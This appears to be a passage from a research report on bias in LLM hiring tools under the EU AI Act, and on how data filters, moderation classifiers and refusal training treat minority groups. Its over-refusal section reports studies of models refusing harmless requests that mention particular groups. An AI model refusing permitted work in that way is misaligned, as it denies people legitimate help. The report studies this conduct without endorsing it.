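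Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant to the system's purpose and sufficiently representative for it. The data must be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible", a qualification missing from the Commission's summary at the top of the page. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom customers will use the system, and a provider may combine several data sets to achieve this. Paragraph 4 adds that the data must reflect the place and circumstances of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. For example, the firm could learn little from the CVs of software engineers in Dublin about how its tool ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in Poland.

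Article 10 mentions several ways of preparing data besides cleaning, including labelling, updating and enrichment. The firm could also add CVs from a group that its data barely cover, correct labels, rewrite its instructions to the model, drop a criterion that has little to do with the job, or switch to another model. Deleting data can work against paragraph 3. If the firm discarded every CV with a gap in employment, its test data would no longer represent parents who had taken time off.

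The provider must record all this in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the provider to describe where the data came from and how it labelled and cleaned them. The provider must also describe the measures it used to test for potentially discriminatory effects and include dated and signed test reports. An authority can therefore question both the remaining bias and the provider's reasons for accepting it.

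### A shortlist with 25% of the men and 16% of the women

Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for jobs at the supermarket chain, and the tool shortlists 100 of the men and 32 of the women. The shortlisting rates are

men: 100 / 400 = 25%, women: 32 / 200 = 16%,

and the ratio between them is 16 / 25 = 0.64. The tool would have had to shortlist 50 women, 18 more than it did, to reach the men's rate.

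Chance probably does not explain the gap. If men and women had the same probability of reaching the shortlist, a difference this large would occur a little over 1% of the time. With a tenth as many applicants, for example if 10 of 40 men and 3 of 20 women were shortlisted, chance could easily explain it. A small employer may therefore never collect enough data to detect a bias that is obvious in the combined data from all of the software firm's customers.

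EU discrimination law sets no fixed number at which a gap becomes unlawful. But US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discrimination, and the example would fail that test. The EU's employment directives distinguish two kinds of discrimination. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of their sex, ethnic origin or another protected characteristic, and an employer can rarely justify it. If replacing "Anna" with "Adam" on an otherwise identical CV raises the score, the problem is probably direct discrimination. *Indirect discrimination* means that an apparently neutral rule or practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. It is lawful if the employer can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

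Statistics can help an applicant establish a presumption of discrimination, which the employer then has to disprove. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British employment rule whose conditions 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet, a ratio of 0.89. The court did not find the difference considerable on its face, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. The gap in the shortlisting example is much larger and would probably require an explanation. The employer might have one, for instance if the job needs a forklift licence that fewer of the women hold.

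Equality bodies have already used this kind of evidence against an algorithm. The campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex. In France, women made up 93% of viewers of an advert for preschool teachers and 6% of viewers of one for mechanics (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). In 2025, the Dutch and French equality bodies both found that Facebook's system for delivering job adverts was discriminatory. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision and argued that its algorithms reach the people most interested in an advert.

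Whether the shortlist is fair also depends on how many applicants were qualified. If 200 of the men and 64 of the women were qualified, and the tool shortlisted only qualified people, then it shortlisted half of the qualified applicants in each group, and the whole gap comes from the difference in qualifications. But if 100 of the women were qualified, the tool shortlisted 50% of the qualified men and only 32% of the qualified women.

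Researchers call equal shortlisting rates "demographic parity" and equal success in finding qualified people "equal opportunity". As Napolitano explains, two other measures compare, across groups, how often the tool recommends unqualified people and how often its recommendations are right. When the groups differ in their share of qualified applicants, a tool generally cannot satisfy all four. The provider has to choose among them, and Article 10 does not specify which to use.

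### Why deleting names may not close the gap

Deleting names, photographs and words such as "she" or "chairwoman" before the model reads the CVs is a natural first step, and it helps if the model reacts to those details. But a CV also contains less obvious signs of sex, such as a women's volleyball team, a degree in midwifery or several years of part-time work. A language model has learned such associations from its training text, so it may still treat male and female applicants differently.

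The selection criteria alone can also cause the gap. If the firm's instructions reward ten years of uninterrupted experience, women who took parental leave will score lower even if nothing in their CVs reveals their sex. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) warns that features such as education and work history can carry social biases into the score or disadvantage some groups indirectly. It suggests asking providers which features they assume will predict good performance at work, and why.

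The firm could investigate with an ablation test, removing one piece of information at a time and rescoring the same CVs. Suppose the men's rate stays at 25%. Deleting names raises the number of women on the shortlist from 32 to 36, and the ratio only from 0.64 to 0.72. Ignoring career breaks as well raises the number of women to 46 and the ratio to 0.92. This would show that most of the gap came from how the tool treated career breaks, and that a name filter alone would have left most of it in place. The firm still needs a separate record of which applicants are women to calculate these figures.

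Using a lower cut-off score for women would close the gap numerically, but it would treat individual applicants differently because of their sex. EU law allows such positive action only within narrow limits. Changing a criterion that the job does not need is usually safer.

### Does Article 10 cover the language model's original training data?

If the software firm trains the model further on its own collection of CVs, Article 10 clearly applies to those CVs. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether it also applies to the trillions of words on which the model company originally trained the model.

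Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, favour a broad reading of the high-risk requirements. They imagine a university admissions tool that repeatedly uses a language model to choose the better suited of two applicants, then combines the choices into a ranking. The tool's maker has also fine-tuned the model on five years of the admissions board's decisions. In their view, the maker must ensure that the underlying model meets the high-risk requirements too, including the duty to examine its training data for bias. They see no difference between a general-purpose model and one built for the task, because the whole system has the same intended purpose in both cases. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, likewise interpret the high-risk rules as including regular audits of the data used to train language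 models.

Hermanns and colleagues accept that the tool's maker probably can't do this. It lacks the means to check the data, and they expect most model companies to disclose as little as they can. Fine-tuning does not solve the problem either, since it is hard to tell what the model has kept from its original training.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) takes the narrower view that an organisation deploying someone else's model does not usually control the training data or have to document them, and that its duty is largely to rely on the supplier's documentation and pass it on. Punzi and colleagues also focus on what the firm controls. They worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist of 94 requirements and 488 questions for a recruitment system that uses another company's model without further training. The questions they print for Article 10 concern the *testing* data: where the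 CVs came from, who labelled them, which languages they cover, and whether they represent the people who will apply.

The Act can be read either way on whether all of Article 10's data duties apply to a firm that builds on another company's language model. Article 10(1) applies to systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data", which describes any product containing a language model. But Article 10(6) limits the duties to testing data when a provider develops a system without such techniques. A firm that only writes instructions for a finished model can argue that it trained nothing, and that the Act has a separate chapter for the company that did.

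The wide reading gives a firm a duty it cannot carry out. Under the narrow reading, often nobody has to examine the original data for discriminatory bias, because the model company generally only has to document any methods it used to detect such bias. A model company that sells its own hiring tool is an exception, because it has the duties of both a model provider and a high-risk provider and can inspect the data.

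The narrow reading seems more workable for a firm that does no training, but the firm must still deal with bias that comes from the model. It must test the finished tool on representative data, and Article 9 requires it to manage risks to fundamental rights whatever their source. If the tool ranks women lower because of something in the model's training data, the firm has to correct the results, choose another model or keep the tool off the market. It cannot filter that data itself, and neither reading gives it the power to make the model company do so.

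### What the model company has to share

Even on the narrow reading, the firm needs information from its supplier, for example about known weaknesses in some languages. Two paragraphs of Article 25, both amended by the Digital Omnibus, cover this need in different situations.

When a company turns a general assistant into a hiring tool, Article 25(2) requires the assistant's original provider to help the company, unless the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The European Parliament and Council added a list of what this help includes: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for tasks such as testing.

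Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component of it, including a language model, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs "to fully comply" with the Act. The provision has no exemption for suppliers that exclude high-risk uses. It exempts free and open-source components, except general-purpose models.

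| What the firm builds on | What the supplier owes |
|---|---|
| A general assistant whose provider has not excluded high-risk uses | Documentation, known limitations and access for testing, under Article 25(2) |
| A general assistant whose provider has clearly excluded them | Nothing under Article 25(2); unclear under Article 25(4) |
| A language model accessed for a fee | Whatever help the firm needs to comply, set out in a written agreement |
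| A free general-purpose model downloaded from the internet | The same in principle, though the two parties may never have been in contact |

Neither paragraph expressly entitles the firm to the training data. Punzi and colleagues note that trade secrets may limit even the short list of information that downstream providers are due under Annex XII. They see contracts as a way to obtain the missing information, but model companies have far more bargaining power than most of their customers.

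A firm that wants to find bias would probably benefit more from access to the model for testing than from access to its training data. Having the model score several versions of 10,000 CVs might reveal how it ranks warehouse workers, which reading a tiny fraction of several trillion words of training data would not. Advance notice of model updates would also help the firm repeat its tests.

The problem is harder if the supplier's terms of service forbid use in hiring. The firm may then be breaking its contract by building the tool at all, so it is in a poor position to demand a second agreement. Hermanns and colleagues expect commercial pressure to limit such exclusions, because an assistant is less attractive to customers if they are not allowed to use it for high-risk purposes.

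### Sensitive data and the duty to look for bias

The firm can compare men and women without special permission under the Act, because EU data-protection law does not treat sex as a "special category" of data. The special categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and companies may normally process such data only under strict conditions. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus created from an older paragraph of Article 10, provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias.

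Article 4a supports a duty that high-risk providers have under Article 10, but for everyone else it is only a permission. *Article 4a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ends by stating that its second paragraph "does not create any obligation" to detect and correct bias. The maker of a general-purpose model may therefore use sensitive data to check whether its model demeans an ethnic group, but Article 4a does not require it to do so.

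The conditions are the same for everyone. A company must secure the data, keep them from other parties, delete them afterwards, use pseudonyms or similar protection, control and document access, and record why it could not have reached the same result with other data. This last condition gives it a reason to start with invented CVs. The company could write 1,000 of them and vary only the names to suggest different ethnic origins. If the scores change, it has found a bias without using anyone's personal data. If the scores stay the same, real applicants from a minority may still do worse because of the schools they attended or the jobs that were open to them, so the company would have a good argument for using real data.

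The ban on sharing data makes testing for bias harder, because the software firm must do the testing but it is usually the employer who deals with the applicants. Article 4a, read literally, prevents an employer from collecting applicants' ethnic origins under this exception and sending them to the firm. The employer could instead calculate the shortlisting rates and send the firm only the aggregate figures.

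The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a narrower rule in their joint opinion on the Commission's proposal on 20 January 2026. Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* reports that the wider permission was one of their central concerns. They wanted lawmakers to keep the requirement of strict necessity and define the scope clearly, according to the National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026). A summary on Mondaq adds that they would have allowed the processing only where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious".

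The lawmakers accepted part of this advice. Article 4a requires strict necessity from everyone, and its second paragraph covers only the kinds of harmful bias that Article 10 also covers, but it has no separate test of seriousness. The authorities' concern is understandable, since a file of applicants' religions and illnesses would be dangerous if it leaked. But without such data, an employer may be unable to tell that its tool disadvantages a religious minority. The exception already applies, so providers can use it to prepare for December 2027.

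### Feedback loops and the employer's duties

A biased shortlist can become the next version's training data. In the example, women are a third of the applicants (200 of 600) but only 24% of the shortlist (32 of 132). If the firm later trains the tool on shortlisted candidates as examples of good ones, women will make up a smaller share of those examples than they did of the applicants. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops that occur.

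It is less clear how this applies to a language model with fixed weights. A hiring tool might store the recruiter's past choices and add a few to each new prompt as examples. The model hasn't learned in the technical sense, but its earlier rankings still influence later ones. A careful provider would treat this as a feedback loop, especially since Article 10 also requires providers to look for bias where outputs influence future inputs.

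*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies a wider gap in Article 10, which assumes a finite data set that a provider can examine before release, although an agent keeps collecting new data as it works. The provider must manage risks for as long as the system is in use, but most of its data duties apply before release.

The deployer bears some of the responsibility after release. Under Article 26, an employer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the supermarket chain feeds applications for warehouse work into a tool designed for office jobs, the resulting bias may be the chain's fault. The chain must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to their fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority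 and stop using the tool.

Some deployers must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* under Article 27 before they first use a system. They are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm those groups could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Deployers must then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

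An ordinary private employer is not on that list. A city council that buys the hiring tool must therefore assess its effect on applicants' rights, but the supermarket chain need not, however many applications it receives. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, opened a consultation on the questionnaire these deployers will have to use. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027. The Digital Omnibus lets these deployers reuse relevant parts of an assessment they have already made under data-protection law.

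### The unfinished standards

Article 10 lacks detail, so providers will look to harmonised standards for it. These are officially published European standards, and a system that meets them is presumed to comply. The two most relevant to bias are still drafts.

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from the algorithm's design, according to the German standards institute's catalogue entry *Artificial Intelligence* (DIN, 2026). It opened for public comment in October. A companion draft, prEN 18284, defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. European standards bodies approved a technical specification on unwanted bias and a report on data quality in 2024, but *Standardised bias?* points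 out that neither is a standard.

Under the bias draft, as Napolitano describes it, the provider starts from the grounds of discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and identifies the groups at risk. For each risk, it chooses and justifies a measure of fairness and, before testing, sets how much error it will tolerate. It records all this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The provider must test the data and the system's outputs, but testing real-world outcomes is only recommended.

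Fixing the tolerance in advance stops a provider from seeing a ratio of 0.64 and then deciding that 0.6 is good enough. But the provider still chooses the measure. The tool in the example would fail a test that required shortlisting rates within 20% of each other, but the same shortlist could pass a test that required the tool to find the same share of qualified men and women, provided that the definition of "qualified" was sound. Napolitano objects that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so a rejected applicant cannot find out which measure the provider chose.

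The public has also had limited insight into how the standards bodies work. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to address this, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Even once the standard is finished, following it would give the software firm a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act. A woman whom the tool rejected could still bring a discrimination claim against the supermarket chain. The court would ask whether the chain could justify the disadvantage, even if the firm had kept within its own tolerance.

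## What do filters do to bias and to a model's usefulness?

Filters can make a language model less abusive, but they often create bias. Since 2021, researchers have repeatedly found that filters for hateful or low-quality text also remove harmless text by or about particular groups, such as African Americans and gay people. Filtering training data can also make a model worse at recognising abuse. The size of these effects depends heavily on the filter, and some of the best-known figures come from studies of word lists and small models that are now several years old.

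### Whose writing does a word list remove?

A list of forbidden words is the simplest training-data filter. The standard example is C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that developers have used to train several well-known models. Its makers deleted every page that contained a word from a public list that included "porn" and "sex". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

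In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The list removed about 8% of all pages, but it removed 42% of the pages that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. When the researchers grouped 100,000 deleted pages by vocabulary, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

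The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. Most of the sample was text the list was meant to catch.

The dialect figures are uncertain because they depend on a doubtful classifier. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier, which was trained on tweets, and asked three native speakers of African American English to check its results on C4. Where the classifier gave a text a 50–60% probability of being in the dialect, the speakers found dialect features in 44.7% of cases. Where the probability was above 90%, they found them in only 23%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The page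 counts in *Data Caricatures* imply that the word list removed 37% of the pages classified as dialect, which is close to the earlier 42%, but both figures rely on the same classifier.

Keeping all these pages would not teach a model the dialect accurately either. Among the texts in C4 that did have dialect features, the speakers judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things.

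### Why classifiers delete a group's own speech

Many developers use a toxicity classifier instead of or alongside a word list. It learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and these examples can mislead it. Much online abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in the toxic examples. Labellers who don't know African American English also tend to mistake harmless sentences in it for toxic ones.

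Suppose 40% of the labelled comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 5% of the others. A classifier with little other evidence might give "My gay uncle teaches maths" a toxicity score of 0.4, and the same sentence without "gay" 0.05. A filter with a cut-off of 0.3 would delete the first sentence and keep the second. It would also delete gay people's conversations with each other and replies that defend them, while a politely worded insult might pass.

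*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured how this affects a model by applying four methods to GPT-2 medium, which is tiny by today's standards. One method trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered its choice of words as it wrote, and the last was an output filter that returned the least toxic of ten generated answers. All four relied on the same kind of labelled comments.

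For the first three methods, the researchers calculated *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each of the n words (or pieces of words) that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The other method had an adjustable strength. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. A model at that setting would be of no practical use, but the gap grew with the strength of every method measured this way.

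The output filter acts only after the model has written its answers, so it could not affect perplexity, but it did affect quality. Crowdworkers compared each method's continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with the original GPT-2's. All four methods did worse on dialect prompts than on White-aligned ones, especially at staying on topic.

A model can also pick up the same association at later stages of training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. The reward models were about 4% less accurate on average with African American English, and often gave the mainstream version of a text a higher score.

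### Filters that select for quality

A quality filter looks for text that resembles a trusted source, so it can favour some writers without reacting to any offensive word. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, a classifier that learns to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

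Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas received higher scores, but each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher where house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. Together, all the social factors explained about 14% of the variation between schools. The filter's scores were also a poor measure of accuracy, since articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones.

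Newer filters still have this problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated language, toxicity or quality filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White mainstream English. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, much as GPT-3's filter did, so it is hard to predict from a filter's design which groups it will disadvantage.

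Two filters can shift the gender balance of the same data in opposite directions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of web pages and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality filter removed 33.1% for the women and 44.6% for the men. When people from post-colonial countries and minorities are included, women made up 21.5% of the people named before filtering. By a rough calculation from these results, the quality filter would raise that share to 24.7%, while the word list, though more obviously unfair, would lower it only slightly, to 21.2%.

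Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones seldom contain enough detail to reproduce the filtering, so outsiders usually cannot tell which of these effects filtering has had on a commercial model.

### Producing abuse and recognising it

Developers filter toxic text mainly so that their models will produce less of it, and this works. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on different selections of data. For one set of models, they scored every page of C4 (without the word list) with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, and deleted pages that scored above a chosen cut-off. The table compares the results with those of a model trained on all the pages.

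| Cut-off score | Data kept | Toxic text produced | Recognition of toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output. On prompts about gender, race and religion, it cut the share of toxic continuations from 3.9% to 1.2%. But the model became worse at recognising toxic text, even though the researchers trained every model further on that task before testing it. It also answered questions less well, perhaps partly because it had seen less text of any kind. When the researchers instead deleted the *least* toxic 8% of pages, recognition improved by 1.4% and toxic output rose by 15.6%.

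Quality filters, which remove low-quality pages, improved most question answering but raised toxic output by 7–11%. Well-written text can still be toxic. In the other collection studied, books were among the best-written sources and also the most toxic.

These results concern models straight after their first training, and companies now train and adjust models much more before release. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether training a model on more abusive text makes its toxicity easier to reduce later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one test, where lower is better.

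| Later treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the cleaner model before treatment, as Longpre and colleagues would have predicted, but less toxic after each treatment. The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

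Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity roughly corresponds to a direction v in the space of the model's internal activity, and steering pushes the model away from that direction as it writes. Because a model has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. The researchers define the *entanglement* of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

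Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for j ≠ i

If the directions for toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also shifts it 0.8 units along the direction for medicine. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. The evidence from Olmo itself is weaker, because simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity detected toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, after training with 4chan.

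Strong steering also made the model worse at predicting text in general, more so in the version with 4chan data, so the score of 2.6 is less impressive than it looks. It is fairer to compare weak steering with 4chan data to strong steering without it. The first did less damage and produced less toxicity on the test in the table (16.3 against 19.8), but more toxicity on a second test (20.1 against 13.3). Adding abusive text therefore looks promising, but the evidence is far from conclusive, especially for models hundreds of times larger.

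Both groups of researchers measured toxic output with Perspective, which sometimes labels neutral text as toxic. Neither tested whether a model treats people equally when it writes politely.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that removing dangerous knowledge from the training data of models that anyone can download builds in safeguards that resist tampering. This is compatible with the 4chan result, because a model has to learn what an insult is in order to avoid one, but most users lose nothing if it never learns how to make a virus. Instructions for making a virus also appear in a fairly narrow range of documents, whereas prejudice runs through ordinary novels, news and advice columns, which no developer could delete.

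### Errors in input and output filters

An input or output filter can fail a group by blocking harmless text (a false positive) or letting harmful text through (a false negative). *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found both errors when it tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They blocked too many replies to hate speech and too many slurs that a group had reclaimed. They also missed hate speech in coded language, particularly against LGBTQ people.

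Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared three newer filters on web sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged. All three flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people:

| Filter | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
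| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Part of the gap may come from differences in vocabulary, since a list of sexual words also matched 76.8% of the transgender mentions and 48.5% of the cisgender ones. Still, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the flagged text in a sample of 500 sentences. That figure is not a general error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed, and both annotators were linguistics students on the research team.

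Dialect causes similar errors in filters for image generators, which also check written prompts. According to *Not Safe for All* (2026), one such filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than the same kind of prompts in standard English. Typos that changed the text by a similar amount did not have this effect, so the filter was not just reacting to unfamiliar spelling. But there was almost no gap for prompts in Indian English, and a different filter caught slightly fewer toxic prompts when they were in dialect.

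*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests language models as hate-speech classifiers by keeping a sentence fixed and changing only the group it mentions. Before the wording was matched, one model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. Once the wording was the same, differences between groups in false positives shrank towards zero, but differences in missed hate speech remained.

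The first measurement is still valid, because people who use reclaimed slurs will have more of their posts blocked whatever the cause. The controlled test is more useful to a developer, because it suggests that better examples of how people use these words would help more than hiding the names of groups.

Results across languages also seem to conflict, but the studies measure different things. Two of them concern separate filters. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) reports that filters score highest in English and do worse in African languages, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual filter, warns that a non-Latin script alone can make a classifier rate a text as less safe. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) instead tests how well chat models themselves resist harmful requests in ten languages. It finds that 22 of 61 model configurations were easier to misuse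 in English than in languages with little training data. A company whose model refuses harmful requests well in Swahili therefore cannot assume that its input filter also works well in that language.

### Over-refusal

Refusal training can go wrong in much the same way as a filter. *Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request, such as a teacher's question about the history of a slur. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 downloadable models, measures both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. Cautious model families refused more requests of both kinds than permissive families did. The models often refused harmless prompts that mentioned prominent racial or religious groups, but consistently failed to block attacks on disabled people. Making such a model stricter overall would block more of these attacks, but it would also increase over-refusal.

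*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that refusal rates varied with the group named in the request. Every model refused requests about Jews or Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. A high refusal rate protects a group if the requests are abusive but excludes it if they are harmless, so the rate alone does not show which groups are worse off.

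Over-refusal has probably become less common. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that newer families of models mostly refuse fewer harmless requests, although newer versions of Google's Gemma refused more. Refusals depended more on the model than on the task or the kind of person the model was told to imitate. By September 2026, the classic tests of over-refusal were close to saturated for six recent models, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). Those tests can therefore no longer distinguish between good models. Models may still refuse unequally on prompts that the tests leave out, such as those in dialect.

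### What can each filter do about bias?

These experiments mostly measured abusive text, blocked text or the quality of answers. None tested whether filtering makes a model treat equally qualified people alike, which limits what a provider can conclude from the results.

| Method | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Reduce the abuse a model produces by default | Remove associations that the model learns from polite text |
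| Refusal training | Make a model decline to write abuse | Guarantee that harmless requests about every group get an answer |
| Input filter | Stop abusive requests | Change how the model handles an ordinary request |
| Output filter | Withhold an abusive answer | Correct a difference that appears only across many answers |

With any of these methods, a provider can reduce the harm to particular groups by testing the filter on those groups' ordinary writing, comparing both kinds of error, and adjusting the filter's cut-off or training examples. If the filter screens training data, the provider has to do this before training the model.

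Removing safeguards does not necessarily make a model fairer either. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares the standard version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" one on questions in African American English. The uncensored model was about as accurate, but its explanations scored 11% higher for ease of reading, which means it simplified them even more than the standard model did. Xu and colleagues had found that detoxification made GPT-2 serve dialect speakers worse. The two studies used different models, safeguards and measures of good service, so a developer cannot use either to predict how a filter will affect a new model.

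## Does bias in a model predict bias in its applications?

Most evidence suggests that bias in a language model poorly predicts bias in the products built on it. A model can associate a surname with wealth and still score job applicants almost equally. It can also appear fair in a simple test and then favour one group in a more realistic task. The studies that find a strong link mostly use very similar tests for the model and the application. A weak link gives lawmakers a reason to require tests of each application, while a strong link would be a reason to correct the model before anyone builds on it.

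### Two kinds of test

Tests of the model alone, which researchers call *intrinsic*, look for associations and stereotypes without giving the model a practical job. An early example is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar numbers for words that people use in similar ways. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, such as male and female terms, WEAT calculates

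s(w, A, B) = (average similarity of w to A) − (average similarity of w to B)

If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the male terms and 0.3 to the female ones, its score is 0.2. WEAT then compares the scores of two groups of words, such as career words and family words. Language model developers more often use questions about stereotypes. In the BBQ benchmark, a standard set of such questions, a model might have to say whether a girl or a boy is better at maths after reading a text that doesn't give the answer.

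*Extrinsic* tests measure whether some people get worse results than others when a model is used for a task. A tester might count how many men and women a CV tool shortlists, or change only a patient's race and see whether the suggested diagnoses change.

Researchers disagree about which tests measure bias in a model and which measure bias in an application. The WinoBias benchmark contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", and tests whether a program can tell whom "she" refers to. Some count this as an application because programs once existed just to resolve pronouns, while others count it as a test of the model alone because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to do this.

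### Evidence from older models

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, trained hundreds of models to resolve pronouns in English or detect hate speech in English and Spanish. The models used word2vec and fastText word embeddings, some of which had been altered to be more or less biased than the originals. The paper compares the embeddings' scores on WEAT, a measure of bias, with the models' accuracy gaps between groups. No correlation held across all the tasks and languages. The clearest was a moderate one for pronouns with word2vec, and there was none for the same task with fastText. In a few conditions the correlation was negative, so less biased embeddings went with larger gaps.

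Part of the problem was that the two tests measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation vanished when the researchers measured the model's bias on sentences that differed from those in the task. One measure then explained only 2.5% of the variation in the other. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models on predicting people's occupations. Some model-level measures closely tracked bias in the task, but the popular CrowS-Pairs benchmark tracked it less closely. A published bias score is therefore more useful to a provider if the test resembles its product.

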